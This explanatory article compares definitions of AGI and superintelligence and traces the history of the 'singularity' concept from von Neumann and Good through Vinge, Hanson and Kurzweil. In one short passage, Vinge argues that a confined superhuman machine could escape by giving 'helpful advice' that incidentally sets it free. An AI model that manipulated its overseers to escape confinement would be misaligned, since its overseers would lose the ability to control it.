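# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and the competing definitions of AGI and superintelligence

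## What does a definition of AGI or superintelligence have to specify?

The technological singularity is something that happens to the world, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of machine intelligence that a particular system may or may not have reached. A person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that AGI already exists and that no singularity is coming. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay, used it for an event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by technology, after which earlier models of human affairs no longer apply. Later writers have also used it for a process, such as a long acceleration of technical progress.

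AGI is artificial intelligence that roughly matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as reading, reasoning and planning. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems, which, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recalls, were what existed when the term came into use in the early 2000s. One program caught credit-card fraud, another filtered spam, and neither could do the other's task. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive domains, so a program that is unbeatable at one board game does not qualify.

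Generality and level of ability are separate. As George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text to continue a passage) were general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is an arbitrary point on the scale.

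Ability can also rise unevenly. Researchers call a system's capability jagged when it is far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits human cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each and grades two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-5 (2025) scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57 out of 100, against 27 for GPT-4 (2023). Jaggedness made the definition of AGI a practical problem, because machines may meet one definition long before another. Toner argues that if machines had improved smoothly from preschooler to PhD level, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose among them.

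### Five choices

In *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suggest that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. Many of these definitions look alike and differ in what they leave unstated. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Dividing these slightly more finely gives five things that a definition of AGI or superintelligence has to specify if it is not to leave the choice to the reader: who the humans are, which tasks count, how to measure success, how reliable, autonomous and cheap the system must be, and whether it must merely be possible, exist, or be in wide use.

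A definition has to specify which humans the machine is compared with. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place AGI at roughly the level of the median person. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, but their standard is higher than it sounds, because full marks require mastery of all ten abilities at once. Morris and colleagues compare the machine only with people who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares it with adults who are fluent and literate in English. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), defends that restriction by arguing that employers do not fill most jobs with randomly selected people. Comparison with the best individual sets a higher standard still, and for superintelligence Genewein and colleagues go further, requiring a system to outdo large organisations of experts.

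The choice of which humans to compare a machine with can determine whether it meets the definition. A machine that translates Portuguese passably beats the median adult worldwide, who speaks no Portuguese, but loses to any competent translator. A definition also has to specify what tools the humans can use. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical preprint, objects to "human-level" partly because nobody has specified what resources the humans have. A mathematician with software is harder to beat than one with a pencil. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans may use tools, including AI tools. Genewein and colleagues tie their threshold for superintelligence to the technology of 2010, because otherwise it would rise whenever people got better machines.

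A definition must also specify which tasks count. Hendrycks and colleagues use a fixed list taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Other definitions cover all cognitive tasks, or nearly all. Each of these leaves something out. Morris and colleagues observe that paid work may miss abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a test of cognitive tasks is not general because it excludes physical ones like walking.

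The common idea of AGI once included physical work. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, it dropped out when researchers saw that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects, and AGI came to mean mastery of what a person can do at a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical work on principle, because they want to measure a mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors, although the history makes the exclusion look like a convenience. A definition also has to specify how many of the tasks a system must manage. "Most", "virtually all" and "every" are very different requirements for a system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others. Aguilera Briones warns that a party that claims to have built AGI can engineer the result if it also picks the tasks.

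A definition that fixes the humans and the tasks must still specify how to measure success, which could be by score, speed, money or the amount of work replaced. Hendrycks and colleagues use a score. The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for, so a system earns little credit for memorised answers. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists that threshold and another, 10% growth in world output. Expert surveys use work replaced, for instance by asking respondents when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

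Aguilera Briones denies that these are rough estimates of the same underlying thing, and the examples support that view. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the iPhone, which has earned billions without being intelligent. A machine may also displace a worker because it is cheap and available at midnight, even if it does not think like a human. The argument for counting jobs is that most people would feel the arrival of AGI through their work, whatever went on inside the machine.

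A system that can perform a task once may not be able to do it reliably, without human help, or at a cost anyone would pay. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do such a wide range of things. Morris and colleagues replied that range is not enough if a model can write code but cannot be relied on to write it correctly. The definitions differ more sharply on autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate six-step scale, from a human who does everything to an AI that acts alone, so a system could count as AGI even if people used it only as a tool. Cost is essential to the surveys just mentioned but is not part of the ten-ability score. METR's own working definition also covers duration, since it includes complex projects that last for months.

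A definition also has to specify whether the system must be feasible, demonstrated or in use. Some forecasters, as Aguilera Briones notes, ask only whether AI could feasibly automate more than 90% of the job roles of 2025, whether or not any employer adopts it. Morris and colleagues require a demonstration that an actual system can do the tasks, but not its release, which brings in legal and social obstacles that have little to do with ability. A definition based on economic growth in effect requires wide use, since a system kept in a laboratory adds almost nothing to world output. Even after release, users may not get the best performance a system is capable of. Morris and colleagues judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be at expert level in principle but perhaps only "competent" in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that brought out its best work. In *Artificial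 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and attribute part of the disagreement over dates to forecasters predicting different stages.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system has measured abilities that nobody disputes. It beats most specialists in the field on written problems, such as a point of contract law, a diagnosis from case notes or a program that would take a good engineer an afternoon. On projects of a week or more, it strays from the task, and a person has to check on it, correct it and restart it. It cannot handle physical objects. The system fares as follows under some of the definitions above.

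| Requirement | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Can take on an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Passes | Breadth is enough |
| Matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Unsettled | The share of long projects in the task list |
| Matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Fails if it cannot store new memories | One missing ability |
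| Does the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, months-long projects included (METR) | Fails | Length of project |
| Is highly autonomous and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Fails | Need for supervision |
| Exceeds large groups of experts in virtually all domains (Genewein and colleagues, on superintelligence) | Fails | The comparison group |

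The system is the same in every row, but a small change to a definition can change whether it qualifies. If METR's definition left out months-long projects, the system might well qualify, because it already works at expert level on shorter problems. Adding physical work to any of the stricter definitions would rule it out, regardless of its other abilities.

The unsettled row is unsettled because the definition by Morris and colleagues is incomplete. They ask for median skilled performance on most tasks, which the imagined system might achieve if the list consisted largely of short written problems. They also write that a system is ruled out if it fails several tasks that people typically manage, and plenty of people can run a week-long project, which this system cannot. They set no pass mark, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. So a reader with complete information about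 the system still could not say whether it is a "Competent AGI", the level they think best fits most earlier uses of the term.

The ten-ability test can't be scored from the description of the system, which doesn't specify why the system loses its way on long projects. If it stores nothing durable from one day to the next, it scores zero for that ability and its total cannot exceed 90. If it remembers everything but plans badly, it loses marks in the part of the test that covers planning instead. Chollet's definition is missing from the table for a similar reason, because the description doesn't specify how efficiently the system learns.

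### Disagreements about words and about the world

Two people who know all this about the system may still disagree about whether it is AGI. They can find out what they disagree about by replacing the word with their own definitions. One might then say that the system answers written problems better than most specialists, and the other that it cannot run a long project without supervision. If each accepts the other's claim, they disagree only about what to call the system. Aguilera Briones interprets a 2023 dispute this way. Researchers had claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, and in Aguilera Briones's view, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disagreed about whether to call it general intelligence.

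Such a dispute can still have practical consequences. Todd grants that people may call the models of early 2026 AGI, and that doing so highlights how much more general they are than their predecessors. He objects to the label because if people are told AGI has arrived and life goes on much as before, they will expect little from what comes next. Aguilera Briones is more concerned with power, since whoever sets the definition also determines when a company can announce success, with consequences for its valuation and its regulators. Both arguments are about what purpose the word should serve, so more tests of the system would not settle them.

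Other disagreements would remain even if people stopped using the word. Todd describes a common claim that the models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right scaffolding, the software that lets a model act over many steps. He replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill. This is a factual dispute, and engineers could make progress on it by building better scaffolding and checking whether the models then finish the long projects. Observers of the imagined system could have the same dispute, because they agree on what it does today but may expect very different things of its successor.

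It is hard to measure how much of the wider debate is of this second kind. Sarma and colleagues, in a paper that language models drafted and human researchers checked, conclude that unclear definitions account for some of the disagreement over AGI, but that a substantial part remains even among people who share a definition and the same information. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Sarma and colleagues group the causes under three questions: whether current methods can produce AGI, how fast an economy would absorb the results, and how quickly capability would then grow.

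## What did Vinge claim in 1993, and where did the word come from?

The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word "singularity" to human history in the 1950s, and Vernor Vinge used it in print in 1983. Vinge's 1993 essay added a full argument, with dates. People often mistakenly credit that essay with coining the word, as a post on the blog Afflictor does.

### Von Neumann, Good and *Omni*

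In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x is zero. Von Neumann borrowed the term in a conversation with a fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled it in a 1958 tribute to him. Vinge quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The two men had discussed how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. Ulam paraphrased von Neumann as saying that this gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. "Essential" also has a technical meaning in mathematics, where a function near an essential singularity approaches no limit, not even infinity. We can't tell from one paraphrased sentence how seriously von Neumann took the analogy, but the sentence is about technology in general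 and doesn't mention machine intelligence.

Machine intelligence came in with the British statistician I. J. Good, who published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. The passage that Vinge quotes contains an argument in five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
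3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is hard to reject if one accepts the definition. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that humans can design, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a better machine. The fourth step is weaker. An explosion requires each generation of machines to find the next improvement without much more trouble than the last one took, and in this passage Good says "unquestionably" without giving a reason. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent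 machine in the twentieth century. Vinge believed that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalls first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He looked for precursors when he wrote the 1993 essay, so he may well have arrived at the word without von Neumann's help. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the dictionary lists no earlier example by anyone in this sense.

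The column already contained both parts of the later idea. Vinge predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought this affected science-fiction writers first, because anyone setting a realistic story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

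Vinge's fiction spread the idea before the essay did. He later cited his novella *True Names* (1981) as describing a machine mind that equals a human one but runs slowly, on hardware weaker than a brain. In the introduction to *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of the essay, an editor credits Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) with introducing them to the singularity. Other authors were also using the word by then. In 1989 Marc Stiegler, writing in the magazine *Analog*, described the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. He credited Vinge but left out superhuman intelligence. By 2011 a writer in the *New Yorker* was attributing the term to the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

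### The argument of 1993

Vinge presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. He argued that humanity was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, because technology was about to produce entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways in which this could happen:

- computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
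- large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- the interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that the users themselves counted as superhuman;
- biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge's singularity could therefore happen even if no machine met any definition of AGI. He called the networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest problems of developing a mind have already been solved in humans. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments to see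 what they could do together.

Vinge told the symposium that the internet was advancing faster than any other project on his list and might bring on the singularity first. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity*, omits this remark. He had also hoped to find that amplification was safer, but he ended up unsure, partly because one of his readers had pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite.

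Vinge gave more than one date for superhuman intelligence. In the abstract, he wrote that humans would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, or by March 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. In the body of the essay, he predicted that this intelligence would actually be created within the same thirty years. He then recalled the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To avoid being accused of moving the deadline, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If the means existed by 2023 and the first superhuman mind appeared in 2029, the thirty-year prediction in the body would be wrong, but the abstract's claim about the means and the 2005–2030 window would both be right. Vinge gave no probability for the window, so we can't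 tell what odds he would have accepted on either side.

Vinge based his forecast largely on computer hardware, which had improved along what he called an amazingly steady curve for decades. Experts disagreed widely about how far it still had to go to match a human brain. At an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032, which is very close to Vinge's window. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

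Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he concluded that self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He could measure a trend in hardware but had none for software, which he thought was the hardest step. This is the weakest point in the forecast, and his later doubts centred on it.

Vinge gave two reasons why progress would then speed up. The first is Good's loop, in which more intelligent entities drive faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. The second is an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would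 bring another speedup of the same kind. Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards. He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. The analogy with evolution makes an acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show whether the change would take days or decades.

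In the 2001 interview, Vinge said that once the creative impetus no longer came from humans, the results would be in some sense unknowable to them. He chose the word "singularity" for a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his account, writers of technically careful science fiction saw this point as an opaque wall across the future. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations put it in the near future.

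Vinge did think people would see the singularity coming. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would also become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, they took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the lag seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

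Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. He argued that advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages, so a ban merely ensures that someone else gets them first. Competition would also defeat safety rules built into the machines, since rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals. Vinge argued only from incentives and didn't examine any real attempt to prohibit a technology. His one example of a ban on thinking machines is from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He thought people could still influence how the singularity began, but admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge might be hard to identify.

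### Weak and strong superhumanity

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules so that people could safely examine their results. Vinge thought physical confinement was impractical, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free.

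Vinge used the term "weakly superhuman" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own.

Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind, which Vinge illustrated with a dog. He asked whether a dog's mind, run so fast that it lived through a thousand years, would gain a single human insight, and he clearly expected the answer no. If someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, the result might be different, but because of the rewiring rather than the speed.

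Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. He guessed that such minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only weakly superhuman minds, and he thought strongly superhuman ones were a better guide to the world after the singularity.

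The distinction affects what would count as the singularity. Weak superhumanity requires only a human-level mind and faster hardware, so if it counts, the singularity could follow human-level AI almost automatically. Vinge accepted as much in 1998, when he discussed uploading, the copying of a human brain into a computer. He wrote that an upload that merely ran faster would not become much greater within itself, but that to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist. Max More, a philosopher who commented on the essay that year, doubted that this would amount to much. He argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get the cooperation of slower people. He also saw no reason why such minds should quickly achieve strong superhumanity, since human scientists have had human-level minds all along and have not managed it.

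Vinge considered superhumanity, of one kind or the other, the essence of the singularity, and in this he differed from von Neumann. Both expected a future that nobody could foresee, but von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of normal progress that had gone very far. Vinge thought that without greater minds to make use of it, such progress would eventually end in "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So a long acceleration in technology, however bewildering, would not be a singularity in his sense unless it produced something more intelligent than a human.

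### Is a posthuman future unknowable?

Vinge made his boldest statement about prediction in 1995. In a *Wired* interview recorded by Elon University, he said he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on that claim, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. A two-week discussion followed in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, whose members were keenly interested in radical technological change.

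Hanson himself objected to Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. The comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, and that a mind low on the scale can't understand one much higher up. Hanson thought the ability to understand other minds depends mainly on whether a creature can think abstractly at all. Humans can, unlike goldfish, and they have sciences of mind to help, so he thought they should be able to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead people looked, as it always has, without a sharp limit. He also thought the word "unknowable" did harm, because it discouraged intelligent people from thinking past a certain point.

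Hal Finney, another member of the list, argued that even the animal comparison leaves some room for prediction. In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he observes that a butterfly understands nothing about people but still avoids them, because its instincts contain a crude model of the world that works for the few things it covers. Humans might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

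Vinge softened his claim. By 7 September, Hanson (1998) could report in *Singularity* that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson found it hard to object to the new phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". Vinge also told the commentators that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he agreed that the word "singularity" unfortunately suggested this.

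That left the timing, which Hanson now took to be the real issue. Most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines may appear in the next billion years and make a world that is hard to envision. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. The only argument Hanson found for this timing was the analogy with evolution, which he took to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He saw two immediate problems. First, progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, with no change in the speed of human brains. Second, computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it.

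Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to show an effect, and that this could change within decades if their growth continued. Hanson answered that even an economy dominated by computers might double only every two years or so. That would be very fast by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

On 16 September Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The definition left open what the posthuman world would be like. Vinge had opinions about that too, and if he had to bet, he would rank the possibilities in this order:

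- a very hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt transition, out of computing spread finely across many small networked processors;
- no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software;
- intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually come to form a single superhuman entity.

"O.K. Uncle," Hanson replied. He had wanted a focused debate about a specific idea, but concluded that Vinge's "singularity" just meant that big changes will come when there are superhumans. Hanson took Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast to be separate from the concept, and thought Vinge would not defend them. This is a little unfair, since Vinge still claimed in his first point that superhuman intelligence is possible after a few more years of progress. But Hanson was right that the definition no longer included the speed of what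 follows. It still included unpredictability, but only as a comparison with the past, and nobody on the list proposed a way to measure it.

The Metaman scenario exposed another gap, because Vinge never specified how a superhuman network differs from a very well-organised group of people. He recalled that when the subject came up at an AI conference in 1982, someone in the audience said this version had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan made much the same case in 1998. Companies and markets already produce things, such as a Boeing 747, that by some accounts no one person fully understands, and a chief executive makes decisions based on more information-processing than any individual could do. If that counts as superhuman intelligence, the singularity is long past, and Vinge's second route, networks together with their users, doesn't obviously rule it out.

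Michael Lorrey suggested that the singularity was really a horizon, which recedes as people approach it because their own abilities grow on the way. In a reply on 19 September, Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might well see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" suggests that whoever crosses it remains the same person. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, an enhancement so great that calling the child an enhanced embryo seems wrong.

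### If the singularity does not come

In 1993 Vinge also named several ways he might be wrong. Neurons might be as powerful as the second minority at the workshop believed, or the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against thinking machines, might be right. In any of these cases, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing new chips. There would be some very powerful machines and impressive digital signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up", and the intellectual runaway would never start. People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted much the same in 1969, though he acknowledged that superhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

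Software became central to this scenario over time. It was the cause of the second most likely outcome in the 1998 ranking. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, his notes for a computing conference, Vinge described a future in which hardware and software level off alongside the one with a singularity. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years after such a levelling-off.

On 15 February 2007, Vinge gave a talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. It begins with a stricter definition of the singularity than his 1993 essay, requiring creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", where the essay had mentioned only greater than human intelligence. A system that surpasses humans in some areas but not others might arguably satisfy the 1993 wording, but it could not satisfy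 the 2007 definition. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring catastrophes.

Vinge thought that if the singularity failed to arrive, the most plausible explanation would be that nobody had worked out how to "do the software". In his scenario, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide the failures. Customers stop asking for faster hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, then breaks down with no physical barrier in sight. Research on materials stagnates, partly because it lacks new computers to support it. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined ageing nerds in 2040 wandering their old-folks homes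 and asking where the singularity was.

In the 1993 version, hardware levels off because engineers can't design it any further, whereas in the newer version it levels off because nobody has a use for more of it. The newer version is harder to recognise from the outside, because the slowdown would look like a problem with chips even though software caused it.

He sketched three futures beyond that age. In one, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War returns and ends in a war that could destroy civilisation. In another, a golden age close to Stent's, the population declines peacefully and everyone gains a high standard of living. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers. He feared that this was much more plausible than the golden age. Nobody knew how deep such falls would be or how long recovery would take, because humanity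 had only its own history to learn from. Vinge's remedy was to start more histories by founding self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. But he wanted no major new programme of human spaceflight unless its first goal was to cut the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, by at least a factor of ten.

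## How did later writers change what "the singularity" means?

Vinge described the singularity as an event, and Ray Kurzweil redefined it as a stage in a long trend. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defines it as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to a rupture in human history. His 2005 book describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Unlike Vinge's definition, neither requires a superhuman mind, although Kurzweil expected such minds to be doing most of the thinking by then.

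### Kurzweil's curve and its two dates

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns says that technological progress speeds up exponentially because people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Each technique starts slowly, takes off and then levels off, but Kurzweil argues that another then takes over. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such technique in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

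Kurzweil's best evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that a dollar could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He then extends the pattern to technology as a whole, claiming that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If it does, the first decade of the twenty-first century will bring 20 years' worth of progress at the year-2000 rate, the second 40, the third 80, and the whole century about 20,000.

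This extension is much weaker than the plot, because there is no agreed unit for measuring general progress. Kurzweil relies on a list of "paradigm shifts", from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with shrinking gaps between them. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, warns that it is easy to cherry-pick events for such lists, and that recent events seem more dramatic because they are close to us. He also describes two analyses of the same turning points. Theodore Modis, who collected them, found that they best fitted a curve already about halfway through its rise, which would later level off. Kurzweil replotted them and found a doubling every decade.

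Economic data also give Kurzweil little support. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Vinge in 1998, notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with little sign that innovation was accelerating.

Kurzweil calls the singularity the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, as it would look to people today. He doesn't expect anything to become infinite. But an exponential curve has no nearly vertical phase, since how steep it looks depends on the scale of the graph, so he needs another way to arrive at a date and compares computers with the human brain. He estimates that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Ten billion people would together perform 2 × 10²⁶. In 2001 he projected that $1,000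 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

In the 2005 book, he brought the second of these dates forward to the mid-2040s and took spending into account. If $1,000 buys as much computing power as all human brains have, a trillion dollars a year buys a billion times as much, which is how he arrived at 2045. He thought machines would equal the total computing power of human brains by the early 2030s, but he didn't count this as the singularity because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. So the date depends partly on how large a multiple he considers profound, which can't be worked out from the trend.

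If a brain does a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil assumed, his forecast would slip by only about eight years. His 2001 dates imply that computing power per dollar doubles about every nine months, so ten more doublings would make up the difference. Software is a more serious problem. Kurzweil accepted that brain-like hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and he preferred to solve the problem by copying the brain's design. He expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from the inside by 2030.

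Kurzweil predicts that human-level AI will arrive before the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can, and his prediction that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His 2024 book keeps both dates.

The sixteen years between them are largely a matter of definition. Kurzweil also believes that a computer that reaches the human level will "necessarily soar past it", because machines are faster than neurons and can copy skills from one another. His forecast therefore puts the singularity, as Vinge defines it, at 2029 or soon after. This is close to the end of the 2005–2030 window that Vinge still stood by in *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

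Vinge and Kurzweil differed more deeply about what would follow the singularity. Vinge thought people could not see past it. Kurzweil recalled that he too had found this difficult in the 1980s, but after twenty years of thinking about it he felt able to describe the result. He predicted that most human experience would take place in virtual reality and that most intelligence would be nonbiological. To people who stayed as they were, he wrote, the superhuman minds would appear to be "transcendent servants", whereas Vinge had thought that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

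Kurzweil's confidence rests on his expectation that people will merge with machines, so that the minds that exist after the singularity will be enlarged human minds in a civilisation that remains human. Vinge had allowed for this too, since closer links between people and computers were one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, and in 2010 he still wrote that humans might "create (or become)" superhuman creatures. Kurzweil turned this possible route into the expected outcome. But even if the merger makes the future intelligible to people who have merged, it doesn't follow that anyone could foresee it in 2001.

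### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who works on the theory of advanced AI, complained that people were mashing different ideas together into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a much bolder one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in the accelerating-change school, which holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The school's bolder claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies such as AI will arrive.

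The event-horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which outside observers can see nothing. Its core claim is that all progress so far has come from human brains, and that technology that improves on them will create a future different in kind. Its bolder claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires at least equal intelligence. Yudkowsky named Vinge as the school's advocate.

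The intelligence-explosion school, which he traced to I. J. Good and belonged to himself, starts from the idea that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can increase intelligence, the result is a feedback loop. The bolder claim is that the loop would run away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to a total of ten before the process died out, while at 1.1 the process would keep growing until it reached physical limits.

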